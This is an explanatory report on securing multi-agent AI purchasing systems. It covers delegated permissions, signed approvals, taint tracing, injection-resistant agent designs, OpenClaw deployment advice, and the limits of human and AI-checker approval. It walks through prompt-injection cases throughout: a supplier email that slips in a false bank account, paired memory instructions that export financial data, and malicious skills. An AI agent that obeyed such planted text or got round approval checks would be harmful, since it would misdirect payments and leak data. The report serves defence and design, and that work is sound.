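Each delegated permission must allow only actions that the one before it also allows. If *G*₁ is the set of actions that the first permission allows and *G*₂ the set that the second allows, then *G*₂ ⊆ *G*₁ must hold. A third permission must satisfy *G*₃ ⊆ *G*₂, and so on down the chain.

Conventional software can check this rule one field at a time. The supplier is in the register, £4,200 is less than £20,000, and the ten minutes fall within the working day. If the payments agent created a sub-agent and gave it permission to pay £5,000, the payment tool would refuse because the amount exceeds the payments agent's limit, even though it is within the coordinator's. A hijacked agent near the end of the chain therefore cannot gain authority that an earlier agent withheld.

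However, the subset rule alone does not cap total spending. The coordinator could issue ten permissions for £4,200 each, all valid subsets of its own authority, and together they would allow £42,000 of spending. The policy service must also keep a running total of spending under each permission and all those derived from it. With a daily limit of £20,000, it would refuse the fifth £4,200 payment because that would bring the total to £21,000.

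Allowing only one payment matters for the same reason. Without that limit or the running total, software that made a payment every two seconds could send £1.26 million in ten minutes, in 300 payments that were each within the £4,200 maximum.

The coordinator has no access to the bank account, but it can still pass on authority to pay if the payment tool requires both a valid chain of permissions and the payments agent's own key. The coordinator does not have that key, so it cannot use the authority itself.

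NIST mentions two specifications that could help with such permissions. With Rich Authorization Requests, a permission could specify the supplier and the amount, rather than just allow general use of a service. Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents, so that authority narrows as they delegate it.

### The procurement scenario with and without limits

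In the agencies' scenario of a single purchasing agent, the company evaluates the agent's broad access only at deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool can then use crafted requests to turn the agent into a confused deputy. Checking the agent's identity does not help, because the requests to change contracts and make payments come from the trusted agent itself.

Suppose instead that the company gives the agent a separate permission for each task. The attacker acts at 14:05, when the only active permission is the one for £4,200. The permission identifies the supplier by number, and the payment tool looks up the bank account in the supplier register.

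| Attacker's aim | Broad, permanent access | One permission for one task |
|---|---|---|
| Change a contract | Succeeds | Fails, because the permission covers only a payment |
| Pay the attacker's account | Succeeds | Fails, because the account is not in the register |
| Pay the real supplier £4,200 before the company has finished its checks | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pay the same invoice again | Succeeds | Fails, because the permission allows one payment |
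| Return an hour later | Access continues | Fails without a new permission |

The early payment is a nuisance, but the company can probably recover the money from a supplier it knows. The large frauds fail because the agent now receives authority for each task instead of holding it permanently. The compromised tool can still mislead the agent, but the agent has little authority to misuse.

Ten-minute permissions can add up to hours of exposure when a company issues many of them. If it pays 30 invoices in an eight-hour day, each with its own permission, and the permissions do not overlap, one is active for 300 of the 480 minutes, or 62.5% of the time. An attacker inside the system would not have to wait long for an active permission. The agencies advise revoking elevated rights as soon as a task is finished. If each payment takes ten seconds and the company then cancels the permission, the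 total falls to five minutes a day, or about 1%.

These limits also depend on who issues the permissions. If a compromised agent can get a new permission by describing a plausible invoice, the attacker can invent invoices. A safer design would have conventional software issue a permission only after matching the invoice with an order and the supplier register.

### Why valid credentials are not enough

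The malicious supplier email gets past most of these checks. The payments agent has the right key, appears in the registry, runs unmodified code and presents a fresh token. The attacker has misled the coordinator, but the coordinator still issues a suitably narrow permission, limited to one supplier, £4,200 and ten minutes.

If the permission includes the bank account from the invoice summary, the attacker receives the money. If it contains only a supplier number and the payment tool takes the account from the register, the money goes to the real supplier. A permission that is tightly limited in amount and time can therefore still be dangerous if an attacker supplied one of its details.

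Authentication shows which agent made a request, but not whether anyone at the manufacturer wanted it. A reader commenting on NIST's post makes a similar point about authorisation, that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. NIST accepts that even strict permissions may fail to limit access. An agent might gain more by exploiting a vulnerability or using credentials that someone left behind. The manufacturer should therefore search its systems for forgotten passwords and keys before it relies on the limits in its tokens.

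### Secure connections and signed messages

The agencies recommend mutual TLS for all calls between agents, and between agents and services, "to ensure non-repudiation". Non-repudiation means having evidence that prevents a sender from credibly denying having sent a message. Mutual TLS provides strong authentication but does not provide that evidence by itself.

TLS is the protocol that protects most web connections. Usually, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, both sides present one and prove that they hold the matching private keys. They then use shared secret keys to protect the messages that follow.

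While the connection is open, the payments agent's software can verify that an incoming message is from the coordinator. But both sides hold the keys that protect the connection, so the payments agent's software could have created the record of that message itself. An auditor therefore cannot later use those keys to prove which side wrote the message.

Mutual TLS also covers only one connection at a time. When the coordinator forwards an approval from the checking agent, the payments agent has a secure connection to the coordinator but no proof that the checking agent approved anything.

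A signed message provides proof that the checking agent approved a payment. The agent's software uses its private key to sign the approval, which includes the invoice number, supplier, amount, intended recipient and time. The coordinator can forward the approval but cannot change it without invalidating the signature. The payment tool can verify the signature before paying, and an auditor can verify it months later. The agencies separately recommend cryptographic signatures for authorised commands, so an organisation that follows all of their advice gets much of the evidence that mutual TLS does not provide.

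*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of best practices, also distinguishes authentication of the connection from methods such as message signatures. The manufacturer needs both. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the invoice as it travels between agents, which a signature does not.

A signature proves only that someone used the checking agent's key, so anyone who steals the key can forge an approval. To verify an old signature, the manufacturer must keep the certificate and evidence that it was valid when the agent signed. These records matter more when certificates last only a few hours.

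### Singapore's control and NIST's open questions

Singapore's addendum covers agent identity and access in control 2.6. NIST has so far mostly asked questions about the subject. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a project and invites comment on what it should cover.

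They ask whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or last only for a task. A permanent identity makes it easier to track an agent's conduct over months, while a temporary one suits sub-agents that exist for a few minutes. They also ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. The ten-minute payment permission works because a payment is predictable. A permission would be harder to write in advance for an agent investigating why a supplier's prices have risen, since each document might lead to another.

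An agent can also disclose restricted information by combining data. Suppose a buyer may see only her own suppliers' contracts, while the records agent may read all of them. If she asks for the average price across every supplier, the agent has permission to read each contract, but its answer may give her information she should not have. Checking each request to the contract database would not catch this unless the check also covered who would receive the answer.

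Singapore's control is therefore more useful to a manufacturer deploying agents now. NIST's project could eventually help more with the technical details, since Booth and colleagues plan a practice guide based on systems built in the centre's laboratories. They are considering established standards such as OAuth 2.0, which issues tokens for limited access, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. The choice could have wide effects because NIST's frameworks, though not binding, often influence procurement standards and regulators' expectations, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes.

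The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session by one of the paper's authors. The centre has since published a summary of the comments but is still inviting feedback on a potential project. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, instead of "AI".

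NIST argues in a follow-up post that many of the problems are decades old and that existing standards already allow short-lived, tightly limited credentials. The argument is persuasive for agents within one company, which controls the agents, the registry and the payment tool. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial project.

### Delegation across organisations

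Suppose the coordinator uses the A2A protocol to ask a haulage company's agent to confirm a delivery. The manufacturer's registry does not list that agent, and the haulage company's systems have no record of the head of purchasing. Each company is a separate trust domain, a set of systems that rely on the same authority for identities and permissions.

Existing extensions to OAuth can connect the two companies' authorisation systems. The manufacturer's authorisation server issues a signed statement that the coordinator is acting for the purchasing department and needs the delivery record for one order. The haulage company's server verifies the statement, applies its own rules and issues a token for that record. Neither company has to create a permanent account for the other's agent, but the haulage company has to trust what the manufacturer says about who is asking and why.

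The arrangement becomes harder to check if the haulage company's agent passes the request to a subcontractor. OAuth tokens can already include a field called "act", which names each agent that acted for another. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Krishnan and Parecki, 2026) points out that this field does not record the limits that apply at each step, and that the authorisation server writes it without cryptographic confirmation from the agent that delegated the task.

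Both weaknesses would also affect the purchasing network. The "act" field could show the payment tool that the payments agent was acting for the coordinator, but not that the coordinator had reduced the limit from £20,000 to £4,200. A faulty or compromised server could also wrongly name the coordinator as part of a delegation chain. If the coordinator's software signed each permission it passed on, the payment tool could detect both a raised limit and an invented delegation.

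In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) argues that existing mechanisms assume a single trust domain and few handoffs, so they cannot adequately express, limit or verify authority that agents keep passing on.

These proposals are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and many never become standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, by Kasselman and colleagues, who include engineers from Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, applies existing standards to agents instead of defining new protocols. According to its official IETF record, a working group adopted the draft and has replaced it with a version under a new name.

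The IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), an individual proposal from July, counts several dozen drafts that address some part of agent identity or delegation. It reports that the IETF's OAuth group expanded its remit in June to include agents that act for users, but that no standard yet defines a portable, unalterable record of which agent used whose credential, for what purpose and through which chain. Another proposal, the IETF's *AI Agent Authorization* (2026), relies on six separate specifications for tasks such as authenticating agents, recording users' consent and passing authority between agents. Two companies might therefore both claim that their products support delegation but implement different parts of it.

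Until these standards are settled, the manufacturer can avoid much of the problem by asking other companies' agents for evidence without giving them any authority. The haulage company's agent could return a signed delivery record, which the manufacturer's software would check against the order. The haulage company would not need authority to approve or make payments, so its subcontractors could not inherit it.

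## Keeping untrusted data away from privileged actions

The malicious supplier email passes every identity check because all the agents that handle it are genuine. The manufacturer can also control where the supplier's text goes and prevent it from determining who receives a payment. Software outside the model has to do this, because a language model cannot reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from a stranger's.

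### Why prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection

SQL is a language for querying databases. Suppose the manufacturer's website has a supplier search box, and the software pastes whatever a visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name could change the command and retrieve the whole register. This is called SQL injection, and developers can reliably prevent it with parameterised queries. The software sends the database a command with an empty slot and supplies the typed text separately, so the database treats the text only as a value to look up.

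In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that many security professionals wrongly expect prompt injection to work like SQL injection. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. The operator's rule and a sentence in an invoice are both tokens in one sequence, and the model can treat any part of that sequence as an instruction.

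Developers can make such attacks less likely to succeed by putting tags around outside text or training models to prioritise certain sources. StruQ, a system described in the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), puts instructions and data into separate structured channels. This resembles a parameterised query, but a model has to learn to ignore commands in the data channel, whereas a database follows a fixed rule. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, conclude that defences inside the model give some protection but no guarantee. They compare the problem to image recognition, where more than a decade of research has not solved the problem of inputs crafted to fool models.

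Blocking known phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can reword the same instruction in many ways. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks can bypass defences tuned to fixed templates.

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". This means the designer assumes that anyone who can get text into the model can use every tool it can call, and limits the tools accordingly. If the remaining risk is still too high, the task may not suit a language model. This judgement is about current models and doesn't rule out a future one with a firm boundary. But the history of SQL injection is a reason not to wait. Attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after researchers first described them, because few websites had adopted the protections.

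### Tracing tainted data through the purchasing network

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore includes a method called taint tracing in its addendum on agents. The system owner marks every input from an untrusted source, follows it through the workflow, and treats everything downstream of it as untrusted. This includes a summary of a stranger's email, because the summary can repeat a false claim from the email. AmChamSG raised practical questions about the method but named it as one of the additions that would help organisations choose controls.

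Taint tracing comes from conventional software security, where analysts follow data from a source to a sink, a place where it could do harm. *Silent Egress* (2026) lists network tool parameters, file paths and credentials as sensitive sinks for agents. When tainted data reaches one, the system can block the operation, ask the user for approval or record the event for later audit. If the operation is a payment, a record alone would only help the manufacturer trace the money after it had been sent.

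The table shows the path of the malicious invoice and where each control belongs. A filter inspects content and removes what looks dangerous. A barrier lets through only certain kinds of data, whatever the wording. An approval leaves the decision to a person.

| Step | Why the data is tainted | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the intake agent | Anyone can write to the inbox | Filter for hidden text and unusual attachments |
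| The intake agent sends its summary to the coordinator | The summary comes from the email | Barrier that passes fixed fields and no notes |
| The coordinator queries the records agent | It chose the query after reading the summary | Barrier that allows one supplier number per query |
| The coordinator forwards evidence to the checking agent | It decides what to include | Barrier that takes the contract terms straight from the database |
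| The payments agent calls the payment tool | The whole chain began with the email | Barrier that takes the bank account from the supplier register, and approval for any change to the register |

The barrier at the payment tool matters most because it does not depend on the agents. The filter is the least reliable, but it needs few resources and would remove crude attacks before anyone has to spend time on them.

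### When everything is tainted

The purchasing network is a level 3 system, so the coordinator decides its next step from whatever it has read. Once it reads the first summary, its context and everything it sends are tainted. The records agent's answer is tainted too, because it responds to a tainted query, even though no outsider has touched the register. After a single invoice, all five agents have handled tainted data. If the coordinator keeps notes, the next day's work starts tainted.

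A label that applies to everything does not help anyone decide what to stop. If the manufacturer handles 30 invoices a day and every payment is tainted, requiring approval for tainted payments means an employee has to approve all 30, while blocking them means no supplier gets paid.

Labels stay more useful in a conventional program than in a language model. If a program calculates *y* from *x*₁ and *x*₂, *y* is tainted if either input is, and an engineer can check in the code that no other input affected it. A language model's output may depend on anything in its context, so under the strict rule one tainted document taints every later output. Suppose an agent reads 20 documents and each has an independent 10% chance of coming from outside. The chance that its output is tainted is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰), even if the answer depends on only one of them.

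Researchers have tried to make the labels more precise by estimating which text influenced an action. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) argue that taint analysis designed for program memory fails on language models. Their system, NeuroTaint, looks for copied content, reworded content, influence on decisions, and text that persists in memory between sessions. In the purchasing network, the attacker's note might cause the coordinator to skip a question to the records agent. None of the note's words would appear in any later message, so a search for copied text would find nothing.

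On a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint was substantially better at detecting flows from source to sink than Fides, an earlier system that enforces labels while an agent runs. Cai and Wen built the benchmark themselves, so independent tests would be more convincing. The strict rule labels far too much, but it misses nothing that passes through a marked input. A more precise system that estimates influence can miss an important connection.

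*SafeFlow* (2026) applies the idea to several agents. It reconstructs the path from an untrusted source through each agent to a dangerous action, and checks that path before the action takes effect. The final rules are fixed, but language models carry out earlier steps, such as annotating intent, and their output can vary. The same invoice might therefore fail the check in one run and pass in another. That may be acceptable for an extra layer of protection, but the payment tool needs a check that always gives the same result for the same invoice.

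### Designs that fix the plan first

Designers can avoid much of this uncertainty by preventing untrusted data from determining which actions an agent takes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they describe six design patterns for agents with more limited jobs.

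In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model turns the user's request into a fixed list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. For example, if a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the plan is to read the calendar and then email John Doe. An attacker who plants text in a calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, but can still change what the email says.

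The pattern therefore protects the sequence of actions but not the data. In the purchasing network, a fixed plan might be to read the invoice, look up the contract, compare the prices and pay. If the plan takes the bank account from the invoice, the network will send £4,200 to the attacker without adding or changing a step.

The other five patterns restrict different parts of the process.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
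|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Get a permitted action chosen, if the attacker writes the request |
| Map-reduce | Isolated models each process one document, and a separate step combines their restricted answers | Falsify the answer for the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never reads outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt a value that the first model passes on without reading it |
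| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Alter the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request from the context after acting on it | Influence the first action |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that searches a folder for this month's invoices and emails the information to the accounting department. In an unprotected design, one malicious file could make the agent read other files and send them to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model examines each file and can return only yes or no. A malicious file can still be counted as an invoice, but the attacker could have achieved that with an ordinary invoice. The main drawback is computing time, since a folder of 100 files needs at least 100 calls to a model.

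### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, follows the code-then-execute pattern and adds checks on the data. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* describes it as stronger isolation than marking untrusted text in the prompt. Suppose an employee asks a CaMeL-style system to pay the latest invoice from supplier 118 if it matches the contract:

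1. A privileged model reads the employee's request and writes a short program to carry it out. It has not seen the invoice.
2. Conventional software runs the program. When the program needs the amount on the invoice, it calls a quarantined model, which reads the invoice but has no tools.
3. The software stores the answer as a variable. The privileged model's program can pass that variable to a tool, but the privileged model never reads what is in it.
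4. The software attaches capabilities to the data, which are labels that govern how a tool may use each value.
5. Before the payment, the software checks the values against the manufacturer's rules. If the bank account came from the invoice and the rules require one from the register, it refuses.

The first three steps stop the invoice from adding or changing actions. Stopping the fraud also requires the last two, because the false bank account is a value in an otherwise normal payment. Those two steps work only if someone at the manufacturer has written the rule about bank accounts, since CaMeL can enforce such a rule but cannot work out that the business needs it.

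The level 3 problem affects these labels less because each one applies to a single value. The account from the register stays clean even though the amount from the invoice, in the same payment, is tainted.

### Stricter plans and definitions in 2026

Protection against poisoned memory must last from one request to the next. *SPA* (2026) describes a system for agents with stored data. The system writes a complete plan before any tool runs, so software can examine how data will flow and which steps depend on it. Saved results keep their labels, and the planning model can refer to these results later without reading them. Tests on the paper's AgentDojo-MQ set, which includes delayed attacks, show a trade-off between strong enforcement and usefulness.

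Researchers also need to define a successful injection, because a useful agent has to respond to untrusted data. The amount on a genuine invoice should affect the payment, so banning all outside influence would rule out the whole network. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitoring software but a model that never obeys untrusted content. An injection succeeds if obeying an instruction in that content leads the real agent to make a call outside the plan or corrupt a value that the plan uses.

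The malicious invoice shows a limit of this comparison, because the false bank account is a claim rather than a command. A model that obeyed nothing in the invoice could still copy the account number correctly, and both agents would then pay the attacker. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) treats such manipulation as a separate problem, because untrusted data can mislead an agent's judgement without the agent mistaking it for an instruction. It proposes that decisions should depend only on the task-relevant content of such data. However, a supplier's bank account is relevant to a payment, so checking for relevance does not establish whether the account details are true.

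### Fields instead of sentences

The dual LLM pattern can also work between agents. The intake agent would read outside text but have no powerful tools, while the coordinator would plan the work without reading that text. Conventional software between them would accept only a supplier number that exists in the register, a short invoice number, an amount and a date. The note about the verified account would not reach the coordinator, because there is no field for it. This check has to run outside the intake agent, since a hijacked agent could ignore an instruction to use the right format.

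A free-text field for the supplier's name could carry a whole instruction. An eight-digit account number field cannot hold an instruction, but it could still carry the attacker's account number, so the designer should leave it out.

An owner could therefore use two taint labels, one for data that might contain instructions and one for data that might be false. After the format check, the invoice amount no longer needs the first label, but it keeps the second until software has compared it with the contract. This removes much of the difficulty with level 3 systems, because the coordinator can still change its plan as it works without a stranger's text entering its context. An attacker could still influence the plan by choosing an odd amount, but could not give the coordinator an argument that the amount is correct.

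The format check works only if messages cannot bypass it, and network segmentation helps prevent that. Segmentation divides a network into parts and blocks any connection between them that is not on an approved list. The coordinator design needs only four of the ten possible connections between the five agents, so a firewall can block the other six. It can also let only the payment tool reach the bank. If an attacker ran code on the intake agent's server, that code could not contact the payments agent directly. Segmentation alone would not stop the fraudulent invoice, which travels entirely over approved connections.

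### What the restrictions cost

All of these designs make agents less flexible. Suppose 24 of the manufacturer's 30 daily invoices match their contracts, and the other six involve a later amendment or a partial delivery. When an invoice mentions an amendment, a coordinator with a fixed plan cannot decide to look for it. The designer could add a branch for amendments, but would have to foresee every other complication too. If employees handle the six exceptions at ten minutes each, the restriction adds an hour of work a day. The format check also adds work when it discards an honest supplier's explanation that half the order arrived damaged.

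Beurer-Kellner and colleagues openly accept this trade-off, because their patterns are meant to stop agents from performing arbitrary tasks. In their ten case studies, a simple assistant for finding and organising files can use four of the patterns, but a software engineering agent can use only one, the dual LLM. Such an agent often has to read an unfamiliar error message or web page and decide what to do next, and the patterns restrict how much that text can influence its actions.

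The manufacturer needs a model mainly to read invoices that suppliers lay out differently, and a quarantined model can still do that. The manufacturer therefore loses far less by quarantining the model than would a company that wants an agent to investigate open-ended questions.

### Applying this to OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent released in November 2025 that people use as a personal assistant through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. It can work with local files, keep long-term memories and install third-party add-ons called skills. It began as a hobby project with few security controls. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), applies IMDA's governance framework for agents to the product.

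By default, OpenClaw has the privileges of the user account that installed it and can open any file that the user can. In a shared Slack channel, it may accept instructions from anyone present. David C instead recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, an agent reading a stranger's message could do only what the operator would let the stranger do.

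Applied strictly, the rule would also stop an assistant from reading a stranger's meeting request and then opening the user's calendar. Splitting the job between two agents can restore some of this function. One could read the request and pass on only a date and time, and the other could check the calendar. IMDA similarly recommends several agents with narrow roles instead of one "all-powerful" agent, though it does not specify what they should be able to send each other.

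Filters are not enough to protect an agent's memory from malicious instructions. In IMDA's example, one stored instruction tells the agent to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares financial reports. Another tells it to export any such collection to an external backup. Each seems reasonable, so a filter that examines them separately is likely to pass both. When the agent prepares a report, it follows both instructions and sends the data to the attacker. If the memory software recorded where each instruction came from, it could block exports that depended on instructions from outside sources.

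Skills are another source of tainted data, and they can include code as well as instructions. IMDA cites scans by the company Koi Security that found 341 malicious skills on the ClawHub marketplace on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. Some skills that posed as video downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers contained software that steals data from Mac users. By late April, a public database also listed more than 400 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw's own code, over ten of them critical. Developers have fixed many of these, but an attacker who can take over OpenClaw itself does not need prompt injection.

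IMDA therefore recommends several barriers outside the agent. It advises users to run OpenClaw on a dedicated device or a separate cloud machine, and warns that a basic software container may not isolate it well enough. All outgoing connections should pass through a proxy, a program that controls which services the agent can contact and can inspect its requests. The agent must not be able to change the proxy's rules. A hijacked agent then cannot send files to an unknown server, although it might still leak them through an approved email account. IMDA also recommends enforcing human approval for irreversible actions through software rather than an instruction in the prompt.

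Some of the advice is harder to apply. IMDA tells users to let OpenClaw retrieve data only from trusted sources, but also to treat external content in general as potentially untrusted. The second instruction is safer, because a criminal who breaks into a supplier's mailbox can send a malicious invoice from a trusted address.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore refers to the case study in its own advisory. According to Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents*, the agency advises individuals to keep the open-source version off devices that hold sensitive data. It asks organisations to use narrowly scoped agents and policy-enforcing proxies, and to assess whether variants such as NanoClaw and Nvidia's NemoClaw meet their security needs. IMDA advises individuals not to use the open-source version for financial transactions, and enterprises not to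 use it in mission-critical systems. Under this advice, the manufacturer could let OpenClaw compare public product catalogues on a separate machine, but should not connect it to the supplier inbox or the company's bank account.

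## Approval, logging and shutting agents down

Narrow permissions and fixed message formats stop many bad payments automatically. Some approvals still depend on facts that software cannot look up, such as whether a supplier has really changed banks. The manufacturer has to decide who gives these approvals while the network is running, and prepare for any that turn out to be wrong.

### Who decides when a person must approve

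The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs a person's approval. In the purchasing network, the coordinator has read the attacker's note about the verified account. If it could choose which payments need approval, the note might lead it to classify this one as routine. Software outside the model should therefore apply the approval rule, using facts the model cannot change, such as the amount.

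The agencies also want agents to stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, which does rely on the agent's judgement. The two recommendations are compatible if an agent can request more scrutiny than the rule requires but not less.

For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies recommend approval by several agents. For high-stakes actions, a person must approve as well. They give no figures, so the manufacturer would have to set its own limits, perhaps like this:

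| Stakes | Example | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Look up a contract | Normal permission checks only |
| Moderate | Pay a registered supplier up to £500 | Several checking agents |
| High | Pay more than £500, or change a bank account in the register | Several checking agents and an employee |

A misled coordinator could avoid needing the employee's approval by splitting a £4,200 payment into nine smaller ones. The £500 limit should therefore apply to the total paid to each supplier over a week or a month.

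### How much people can review

If the network grows until its agents take 1,000 actions a day, reviewing every action for two minutes would take about 33 hours. The manufacturer would need at least five reviewers working eight-hour days. Reviewing only the riskiest 5% would take 100 minutes.

The saving depends on ranking the actions correctly, because the reviewer never sees a fraudulent payment that falls outside the top 50. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a 2026 paper on reviewer fatigue, people agreed only moderately on the risk of 125 agent actions, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The manufacturer could test its ranking by also reviewing ten random actions a day from the other 950. If 1% of those 950 were bad, 20 days of samples would have about an 87% chance of including at least one bad action.

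Reviewers may also fail to notice a dangerous request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using a coding agent that asks permission before it runs commands. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced a genuine request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

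Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was promoting the classifier as a replacement for manual approval, and real users might do better than the testers, who had no projects of their own at risk. In ordinary sessions, though, users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most of the permission requests are probably safe, which explains part of the difference. People may also examine occasional large decisions more closely than frequent small ones.

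If attention fades this quickly, reviewing only selected actions can catch more harmful ones than reviewing them all. Suppose ten of the 1,000 daily actions are harmful, and each reviewer catches 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. Five reviewers who split all 1,000 actions equally catch 8% on average, or 0.8 of the ten. If the ranking puts eight harmful actions in the top 50, one reviewer checking only those 50 catches about 1.4. More than eight of the ten still get through, so other safeguards are needed besides approval.

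Too many approval requests can also lead people to stop reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80 reports, including some where users had turned off all prompts. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

### What an approval request should show

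*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of approval request. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A hidden instruction gets the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a reviewer can recognise the violation only by knowing how the agent made the file.

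The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to the four designs. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| Information in the request | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
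| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the estimates range from about 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, the two fullest designs each led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30. Reviewers using the last design also refused about 14% of legitimate requests.

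For the fraudulent invoice, a useful request would show the old and new bank accounts side by side and state that the claim of verification came from the supplier's email. A request to "pay £4,200 to an approved supplier" would leave out both facts.

### Approval by several agents

Agents used as checkers do not get tired, and the block rate of Anthropic's classifier stayed the same however long a session lasted. But several agents may make the same mistakes.

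Suppose three checking agents each miss 10% of bad payments, and any one of them can block a payment. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.1% of bad payments (0.1³). But suppose half of each agent's 10% comes from a shared cause, such as a summary that omits the old bank account. All three then miss the same 5% of bad payments. To reach 10% in total, each agent must independently miss about 5.3% of the remaining 95%. The share missed by all three is therefore 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.053³), or just over 5%. This is about 50 times the rate for independent errors, and adding more checkers would never bring it below 5%.

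| Approval rule | Bad payments missed, independent errors | Bad payments missed, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| One agent must approve | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Requiring all three approvals also blocks more payments to honest suppliers. If each agent independently rejects 5% of such payments, the three together block about 14%.

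Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

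An approval decision is either yes or no, so two checkers that are both wrong always agree. How often they are wrong about the same case matters more for payments. In the example with shared errors, the correlation between any two agents' mistakes is about 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail together.

Measured correlations are similar. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well nine models from seven families judged the logical relationship between sentences, and found an average correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each model was right more than 90% of the time on one dataset, but the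 correlation between their errors was 0.56.

Both papers convert the average correlation, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For the three models with a correlation of 0.56, *n*ₑ is 3/2.12, or about 1.4. Kohli's nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also concludes that adding agents has limited benefit. The *n*ₑ figures measure how much information the votes contain, not the chance that every checker misses a payment.

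Mixing different kinds of models helps somewhat. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim added five small models with publicly available parameters to six leading commercial ones, which raised *n*ₑ from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone, at 91.5% against 93.3%, so greater independence does not make up for weak checkers.

A majority can also outvote the one model that is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. The majority was right on 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. These results favour letting any single checker block a payment, if the manufacturer can tolerate the false alarms.

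People and software can also fail on the same cases. In the tester study, Anthropic's classifier let through 116 dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of these, about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. People reviewing commands that a classifier has already passed may therefore add less protection than their overall record suggests.

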